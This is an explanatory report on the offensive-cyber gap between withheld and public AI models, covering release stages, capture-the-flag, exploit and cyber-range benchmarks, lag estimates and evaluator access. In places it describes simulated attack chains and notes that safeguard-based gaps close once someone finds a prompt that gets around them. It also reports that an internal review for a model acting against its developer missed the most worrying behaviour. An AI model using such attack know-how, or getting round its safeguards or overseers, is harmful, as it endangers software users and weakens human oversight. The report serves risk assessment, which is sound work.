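# The cyber gap between unreleased and public AI models, and how to assess risk before release

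## The stages between training and public release

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce both. The most capable models can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make software do something its makers never intended, and can write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. This skill is dual-use because software companies can use it to repair their products and criminals can use it to break into them. The most valuable vulnerabilities to find are zero-days, which the software's maintainers do not know about and for which no fix exists.

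Developers do not release every model they build. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available, largely because of its cyber skills. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its strongest cyber features to a small group of testers. An unreleased model is one that the general public cannot use, even if the developer's staff or selected partners can. The cyber gap is the difference in offensive cyber ability between the best unreleased model and the best public one on a given date. To judge this gap, an outsider has to know which version of a model is being discussed and what stage of release it has reached.

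### From checkpoint to customer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes most of the stages the model went through, so this section uses it as an example. The first stage was training, during which Anthropic saved copies of the model at various points. These copies, called snapshots or checkpoints, differ in their abilities. Anthropic also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. At this stage, only the developer's staff can run or test the model.

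Test results from this period need careful interpretation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that benchmarks may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned. Because its biology trials with human participants take so long, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, then used automated scores to argue that the snapshot was comparable to the released model.

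Internal use of Mythos Preview began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had let staff use previous models as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training. For Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group had access and a team ran about a dozen quick assessments for signs that the model might act against the company from inside its own systems. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent hidden goals, and an early version then went into wide internal use, six weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card. The company later acknowledged that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model for real work. OpenAI took similar precautions with Astra. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, required alignment tests (checks on whether the model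 acts as its developer intends) before internal use, and restricted access for an initial period before letting staff at large use Astra as a coding agent.

Outside evaluators get access by invitation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government bodies, the research organisations METR and Epoch AI, and other partners who chose how to test its cyber skills. Those cyber partners tested an early snapshot, while Anthropic ran its own cyber tests on the final one. Some outside pilot users also had early versions, so internal use and outside access overlapped.

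Restricted release began on 7 April through a programme called Project Glasswing. The users were now partner organisations that maintain important software, and the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers, which are automatic detectors of suspicious requests, but did not block anything, so that defenders could work freely. Partners could try the model on their own code, while researchers outside the programme had only Anthropic's account of it. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi counts only one earlier model that its developer at first withheld from the public altogether, OpenAI's GPT-2, though that count can only cover models that developers have announced.

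The last stage is public release, which Anthropic reached with successor models. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (2026) states that the two have the same weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

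Anyone can test Fable 5.1, but only with its safeguards in place, so a failed exploit task may mean that a classifier blocked the attempt, not that the model lacked the skill. Invited evaluators can see more because Anthropic gives them versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting, but every enterprise customer can use it indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

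OpenAI compressed the last two stages into days. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Unreleased models and internally used models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, running evaluations, safety research and maintaining core systems. The paper rejects a common definition of internal deployment, in which a developer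 makes a system available exclusively to itself.

Their reason is that most worries about internal use do not depend on who else has the model. If an AI agent is editing the code that will train its successor, what matters is how long it runs unsupervised and who checks the changes, whether or not customers can buy the same model. Unreleased models, which Charnock and colleagues describe as available only, or almost only, to their developer, pose a related but distinct problem. Outsiders struggle to tell how capable the most advanced ones are, and therefore how much damage a thief could do with a stolen copy.

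A developer might sell a model to the public while its own engineers run it without safeguards to maintain the company's training systems. This seems not to be internal deployment on the exclusive-access definition, since the public has the model too, although that depends on whether "the system" includes the safeguards. It clearly is internal deployment on the definition by privileged tasks. Whether the model is unreleased is harder to say. Customers can use the weights, but not the configuration without safeguards. The configuration matters more for cyber purposes, because an engineer can use it to get exploit code that a customer cannot. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ in much the same way, except that the additional access goes to vetted users instead of engineers. A comparison of unreleased and public models based only on weights would show no gap between them.

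A finished model that sits unused on a server is unreleased but not internally deployed in Charnock and colleagues' sense, because it does no work. It cannot leak a document or take down a server, but someone could still steal it. If it is better at hacking than any public model, the cyber gap has already widened. Such a model would seldom stay idle for long, since Charnock and colleagues think that models exclusive to their developer are very likely to be used for privileged tasks. Mythos Preview was nearly idle during its 24-hour review, when a few people tested it while the rest of the staff waited.

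### What a system card contains

A system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, and it usually accompanies a release. The card for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. It covers training data, the release decision, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy, cybersecurity, alignment, the model's possible welfare, general benchmark scores and staff impressions. Cybersecurity takes up seven of those pages, with more detail in a separate blog post. In the September card, the cyber chapter is about twice as long, and half of it covers how well the safeguards work, which became urgent once the public could use the model.

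Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. The company wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing the next generation for general access, along with the safeguards that generation would need. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish a discussion whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. This discussion can appear "in our System Card or elsewhere", so publishing a full card went beyond what the policy required. Anthropic states in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold the model.

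Cards also change after publication, so anyone quoting one should check the date of their copy. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, in one case to correct health benchmark scores after finding a misconfigured test.

### Three kinds of cyber test

Developers often test a model's cyber ability at three points, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). They test before adding safeguards to find the model's maximum ability, and again afterward to see how much the safeguards reduce it. They also test as close to release as possible, because late training may have changed the model. Most of the tests are variations on a few designs.

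The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle that ends when the player finds a hidden string. A typical puzzle might be a small website whose login form passes whatever the user types straight to a database, and the model has to find an input that makes the database return the string. Cybench, a public collection, holds 40 such challenges from four hacking competitions. A pass is evidence that the model knows a technique and can apply it when told what the goal is and that a solution exists, assurances that real attackers don't have. Solutions to old competitions also circulate online, so a model may have seen the answer in training. The puzzles have also become too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger model.

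Exploit benchmarks use real software with known flaws. Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks gives the model a general description of a weakness in an open-source program, and the model must reproduce the flaw. Anthropic built a more demanding test from the Firefox browser. It gave the model 50 categories of crash that an earlier model had found in version 147 and asked for an exploit that would copy a secret file, which web page code should never be able to do. The model got five attempts at each category, and a controlled crash earned half marks. A pass means that the model can turn a real bug into a working attack on that component. The attack might still fail against an ordinary user, because Anthropic left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines damage, and other defences. The test also does not measure whether the model could have found the bug unaided.

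A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole operation. It might start on one office computer, find a password that an employee has reused, use it to log in to a server, and from there reach the customer records it was told to copy. The outside testers of Mythos Preview used ranges with similar weaknesses, including outdated software and configuration errors, and estimated that one range would take an expert more than ten hours. A model that completes a range can plan, recover from mistakes and link many steps together, which no single puzzle requires. But the ranges had no active defenders and little monitoring, so the testers drew a conclusion only about small, weakly protected company networks.

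Failure on any of these tests is harder to interpret than success, because results depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so they treated its scores as a lower bound. Elicitation methods also differ between developers, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this makes their scores hard to compare.

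### Capability and risk

Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity is "Critical", and Astra was its first model to reach it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this means Astra can, given suitable tools and access, find zero-days in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI could still release Astra, but it had to strengthen its protections, including for internal use. By contrast, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although no threshold in its policy required that.

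The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies mostly set thresholds for capability rather than for risk, meaning the probability or amount of harm, because capability is easier to measure, though it is a less direct guide to the danger. Even so, several companies' thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and neither word has an agreed standard.

A capability is what a model can do under good elicitation. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well their targets are defended. For example, if a model can write a working exploit for a flaw in a popular browser, the risk can change while the model's ability stays the same. If only the browser's own engineers use the model, they will probably fix the flaw, which makes the world somewhat safer. If anyone can pay to use it, some buyers will attack people who have not updated their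 browsers. Once nearly everyone has installed the fix, the exploit is of very little use.

Developers handle these other factors through threat modelling, writing down who might attack, with what skills and resources, against which targets and in what steps. Their frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers whom a model could make more capable. Developers give little attention in their thresholds to skilled, well-funded groups, such as those that work for governments, although the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these groups may be able to do the most harm. A model can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because people give a more capable model harder jobs and watch it less closely.

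## What the cyber gap consists of and how to measure it

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview looked about level with GPT-5.5, a public OpenAI model, on one cyber test and far ahead of it on another. Both results were valid, because the size of the cyber gap depends on which versions of the two models the testers use, what the safeguards let through, how much computing the testers pay for and which skill the test measures.

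### Three sources of the gap

The simplest source of the gap is a better model, such as Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. As Mosk explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), its hacking skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. This kind of gap closes when a developer releases an equally good model.

Two customers can also have the same model with different safeguards, as with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI does something similar through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security. The public Astra and the less restricted version for approved users therefore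 differ in which requests they will answer, even where their weights are identical.

Safeguards can account for nearly all of the gap that a customer sees. SecurityBrief UK reports an internal OpenAI test of advanced cyber requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining more rights on a system than a user should have. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that came before Astra, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% when used through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model built on Sol, completed 95.0%. These figures mostly measure how often the models refuse. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Sol found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems when Irregular tested it without its cyber safeguards.

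The gap can come from both sources at once, as it does with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) presents it as a more permissive version of Sol, but OpenAI also trained it to be more capable, so readers can't tell from its 95% how much of the difference comes from skill. The distinction matters because a gap that comes from safeguards can close in an afternoon if someone finds a prompt that gets around them or steals an approved user's password, while a gap that comes from the weights lasts until someone steals them or builds an equally good model.

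The remaining source is a difference in elicitation. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing budget brought roughly the same additional progress, and the study found no plateau.

A user can therefore sometimes close part of the gap by running a public model for longer. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and concluded that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic had indicated that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as one of its Opus models. A comparison at equal cost may therefore show a smaller gap than one at equal numbers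 of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

To find out how much of a gap comes from the weights, testers have to remove the safeguards from both models and give them the same budget. That is the right comparison for assessing the risk from theft, but a test of what a paying customer can do has to keep the safeguards on.

### Score difference and lag

The more direct measure is the difference between the unreleased model's score and the best public model's score on the same test at the same date. If the unreleased model solves 60% of the tasks and the best public model solves 40%, the gap is 20 percentage points. This measure doesn't require scores from earlier dates, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

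Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several suites, with these average success rates (for FrontierCyber, the share of challenges solved):

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1 |
| Simulated network attacks, short tasks | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation, short tasks | 85% | 100% | 15 |
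| FrontierCyber, real systems | 15% | 38% | 23 |
| CyScenarioBench, long operations | 27% | 59% | 32 |

On the short network tasks alone, the two models look nearly equal, but Sol scored so close to the maximum that Astra could not have beaten it by much. A test can also be too hard to show a difference. Neither model solved anything on FrontierCyber's "Elite" level, so the measured gap there is zero.

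Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real phones, databases and networks with their defences in place. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look, so a success is closer to a real attack than solving a puzzle is. However, the set of challenges changes between assessments. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in Irregular's earlier assessment and 34 of 226 (about 15%) in the later one. This apparent five-point gain for the same model is a good reason to compare models only on the same snapshot of a benchmark, as Irregular did for Astra.

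The other measure is the lag, the time until a public model matches the unreleased one. It expresses results from different tests in the same unit, months, and is closer to what defenders want to know, which is how long they have to prepare. Measuring it requires choosing a start date, which could be when the developer announced the model, when partners received it or when the developer's own staff began using it. It also requires deciding what counts as a match, because a public model may equal the unreleased one in tests without safeguards and still refuse to help an ordinary customer. Until a public model catches up, only a lower bound on the lag is known.

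### Converting a lag into task length

Researchers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon. They record how long human experts need for various tasks, then estimate the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI uses 80% reliability for its cyber horizons.

Suppose that the horizon of the best public model doubles every *d* months. Write *H*(*t*) for that horizon in month *t*. Then

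*H*(*t* + *L*) = *H*(*t*) × 2^(*L*/*d*).

If the unreleased model has a lag of *L* months, a public model will match it in month *t* + *L*, so its horizon today is the one that public models will have by then. Dividing by today's public horizon gives the ratio between the two models:

gap in task length = 2^(*L*/*d*).

AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. With *d* = 4.7, a model four months ahead has a horizon 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, times as long as the best public model's, and a model seven months ahead has one about 2.8 times as long. If the best public model could reliably handle jobs that take an expert three hours, a model seven months ahead could handle jobs of a little over eight hours.

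Other estimates of *d* give smaller factors. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus's headline results use 50% reliability, so its horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's, but the same formula applies.

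| Estimate of the doubling time | *d* in months | Factor for a 4-month lag | Factor for a 7-month lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The conversion assumes exponential growth with a constant *d* throughout the lag. It also assumes that the lag and the doubling time apply to similar tasks at the same reliability. The newest models cast doubt on the first assumption. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" the 4.7-month trend, but could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. Both models had also saturated AISI's test suite, so their own horizons are very uncertain.

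If growth has become faster, the table understates the gap. With a hypothetical doubling time of three months, a seven-month lag would mean a factor of about five. If there was a single jump, no constant *d* describes the period, and comparing the two models' horizons directly is better than using the formula. In either case, the factor measures task length, and a model that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long won't necessarily do 2.8 times as much damage.

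### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI made GPT-5.5 public on 23 April. An AISI cyber range and a benchmark called ExploitBench give conflicting results for the two models.

The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 reportedly also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The lag on this range was 16 days, counted from Anthropic's announcement.

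The ExploitBench results suggest the opposite. In the scores Mosk reports, Mythos Preview (57.2) led GPT-5.5 (40.7) by 16.5 points and Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1) by 19.1. He describes Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's most capable public model at the time. The scores come from OpenAI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models.

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different checkpoints. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. When it tested a later checkpoint, which Anthropic had given to its partners, the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system which no model had completed before. GPT-5.5 had caught up with a version of Mythos Preview that was already out of date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*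 (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found the early version very close to GPT-5.5 and the April version much stronger. Its ExploitBench data for Mythos Preview come from the April version.

However, the number of attempts is small. The two Mythos checkpoints succeeded in nine of their twenty runs, split six to three. If those nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about 37% of the time. The range results alone are therefore weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better, but its success on Cooling Tower strengthens the case.

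The two tests also measure different skills. The range tests whether a model can complete a long operation. ExploitBench contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and must write an exploit that works with the standard defences on. It earns credit on a ladder of 16 capabilities, such as reading any part of the program's memory, and gets full marks if it can run code of its own choosing. A model could be very good at this and still fail to complete a long operation across a large network.

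The measured gap also depends on how a benchmark is scored. A count of completed attacks gives no credit to an attempt that stops at step 31, whereas ExploitBench gives credit for each level reached. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, well below the maximum, so the benchmark still had room to show a lead. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, which would explain why the two scores are so close.

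A 16.5-point lead doesn't correspond to a specific number of months, either. Calculating a lag from ExploitBench would require the date a public model first reached 57.2.

The measured gap also depends on the start date. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is 58 days instead of 16 if it is counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Mosk reports that the launch partners were already using the model in March, which gives a start date in between. The 58 days are approximate because the version staff first used may not have been the one AISI tested.

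For the stronger April version, CyScenarioBench gives a rough estimate of the lag. Irregular's test requires a model to carry out a whole operation, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June together with Fable 5, the public form of the same model. On this test, the model underlying a public release therefore overtook Mythos Preview 63 days after Preview's announcement and 105 days after its internal use began. But Fable 5's safeguards block high-risk cyber work, so the lag continued for its customers, who did not gain the skill that the score measures.

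The early checkpoint's lead on one range lasted 16 days after the public heard of the model. The 105-day figure is probably more useful to a company deciding when to begin a risk assessment, because it runs from when a highly capable model came into use until the developer sold an even better one.

### Whether Mythos Preview was a leap

Epoch AI's review separates two skills that Anthropic's announcement had mentioned together, discovering a flaw and exploiting it. An attacker needs both.

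For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted models by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. That puts GPT-5.5 four or five months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview, though the intervals overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller. These figures measure distance from a trend line, so they are not lags in the sense used above, which is the wait for a particular public model.

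Much of the result comes from a few tests. The largest jumps were on ExploitBench, the related benchmark ExploitGym, AISI's ranges, and a set of financial programs that Anthropic assembled and ran itself. Most of these tests come from outside Anthropic, so the lead in exploitation is hard to dismiss as marketing.

The evidence for a leap in discovery is weaker. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used public records instead. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but so could higher spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spent on running them.

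There is some evidence that public models could have found vulnerabilities that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models recognise several of them. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this is only partial support. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code before Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so even a much better tool might find little there.

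XBOW's tests suggest that Mythos Preview has a real but moderate advantage. It missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW compares it with GPT-5.5 using odds, meaning successful finds divided by misses. Mythos Preview had odds of about 11 and GPT-5.5 about 7.5, which correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%. The lead looks large on a chart of odds, which give a better sense of how many flaws slip through, but the success rates show that GPT-5.5 already found most of them.

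Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, and that its advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The two are connected because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. This saves human reviewers a lot of time even if the model finds no flaws that others would have missed.

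### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Cyber

The next large increase came from OpenAI's Astra, which scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, about twice Mythos Preview's 29.2%. The comparison is approximate because Irregular's set shrank from 11 scenarios to 10 between its tests of Sol and Astra. Astra also found and exploited zero-days that Sol had missed, including a flaw in a widely used database that let an attacker run commands on the server. In a browser, it achieved code execution only with the content sandbox switched off, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

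On 5 November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could use them and help write fixes. Only selected Daybreak Red customers can use it, so it counts as unreleased in this report.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. Astra's reported score is 42.4%, about six points lower. ExploitGym contains 898 vulnerabilities, and a model passes by using the given vulnerability to run its own code. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of them. If OpenAI used the same set, GPT-6 Cyber solved about three quarters of the solvable tasks and Astra about two thirds.

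Refusals do not seem to explain the whole difference, because OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber did better on most cyber tasks even when Astra attempted them. Irregular reportedly found the two models broadly comparable, which is compatible with a modest lead on one benchmark. The difference in weights is therefore probably small, and the larger difference for a customer is which requests each model refuses.

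Older ExploitGym scores do not fit into the same series. In June, Neowin reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. In November, Help Net Security reported 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a newer model that OpenAI had said was better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on this benchmark. The test conditions had probably changed, so combining the June and November scores would show a decline that most likely never happened.

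AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. AISI spent five months building it to simulate a hardened company network with no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it could finish and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12. The two Astra models have equal scores but differ in cost, with a typical successful run costing $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

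Those results are for the models without their public safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI thinks the models can probably do more than these results show. However, a configuration error made the test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network also had no security team responding to the attack.

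### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where no developer can monitor it. When such a model matches an unreleased one, the gap closes for attackers as well as paying customers. A public model behind safeguards does not close the gap for attackers in the same way.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance, then counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months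 before it. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

Results for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, differ more between the short tasks and the range. It matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker and older model, on the range. It may lack particular hacking skills or be unable to keep a long plan going, and the range scores fit either explanation. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

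This lag starts when closed models become publicly available, so it excludes the time developers had those models before release. The lag behind unreleased models is therefore longer. The estimate also doesn't show that open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warns against reading it that way.

More recently, AISI has said that open-weight models with abilities comparable to those it saw in Zero Energy may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. The older estimate gives a similar date of January to April 2027, which is 4 to 7 months after Astra's release in September 2026. This assumes that open-weight developers keep the pace they had before the jump.

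## Why many evaluations cover only public models

AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag does not count the time before public release, and many other studies leave out unreleased models. Usually the researchers could not get access to them, but other reasons include contracts, cost, the need for repeatable results and the wish to stay on good terms with developers.

### Reasons to test only public models

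Most researchers can access only public models. Mosk notes that Project Glasswing left out independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and earn a reward for each valid report. About 7,200 people and teams outside the software vendors received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024, so the restriction excluded many of the people best able to judge an unreleased model. Professional evaluators also depend on developers to grant them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many independent organisations use the same interfaces as any customer or get brief access before release, which has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

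Outside testers who do get access to unreleased models usually sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers. One excerpt makes OpenAI's non-public models and their outputs confidential and requires testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Non-public models include "versions and snapshots" that are still unavailable to the public on the planned publication date, so results from an early checkpoint can remain confidential after the finished model is released. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial and academic publications from confidentiality if their results come from a generally available version.

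So far these terms seem to have changed little in what METR publishes. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and had to delete a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper, because OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, but METR could freely publish anything based only on public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed no conclusions in either case. However, readers cannot verify this independently, and METR warns against treating the Sol evaluation as formal oversight.

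Researchers also want others to be able to repeat their work. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, put their code online along with the transcripts of every public model they tested. They also tested Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement, but they released no transcripts for it, and outsiders cannot rerun those tests. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) offers a partial solution. It uses fixed prompts, repeated attempts and saved transcripts to test whether other models can find six vulnerabilities that Anthropic linked to Mythos Preview, though it can't confirm how Mythos Preview found them.

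Repeating an evaluation exactly requires the same version of the model as well as the same test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends stable access, which lets evaluators keep using a model after newer versions have replaced it. It also warns that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the tested version no longer represents the released one. This happened with Mythos Preview, where AISI's results for an early checkpoint were out of date within weeks. Developers also update and retire public models, but a public model at least has a name and a release date that other researchers can look up.

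Comparing developers is also easier when all the models are public. A team that buys access to public models can apply the same rules to all of them, whereas each developer sets its own terms for unreleased ones. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same six tools and a limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They rejected a time limit because some companies' servers are slower than others. Under the two-hour limit in ExploitGym, some models completed about eight times as many turns as others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided their most capable internal models. This access was close to what would be needed to measure the gap directly, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

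Cost is a weaker reason, because testing public models is expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that larger tests use more and more computing. One evaluation company was asked to build a benchmark from unpublished vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Researchers can spread tests of a public model over months, but before release they may have only days and have to share one connection, with a usage limit, with other groups. However, OpenAI offers its outside testers payment or free use of its models, so an invited evaluator may spend less than one who buys access.

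Finally, evaluators need the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." METR openly acknowledges that this affects its work. For the Frontier Risk Report, it let companies leave the project silently and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers can undermine evaluators' independence if they have too much control over their access, notes or records.

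A group that tests public models without the developer's help avoids these pressures, but may be able to test fewer models. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven reports from September 2024 to November 2025. METR produced eight in partnership with a developer and three with no company involvement. Those three all cover DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

### Irregular's public-only report

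Irregular had closer access than most evaluators. It works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, and OpenAI lists Irregular's GPT-5 assessment among the outside work it reviewed before publication. Yet Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which covers results up to November 2025, includes only data from public models, according to a note near the top.

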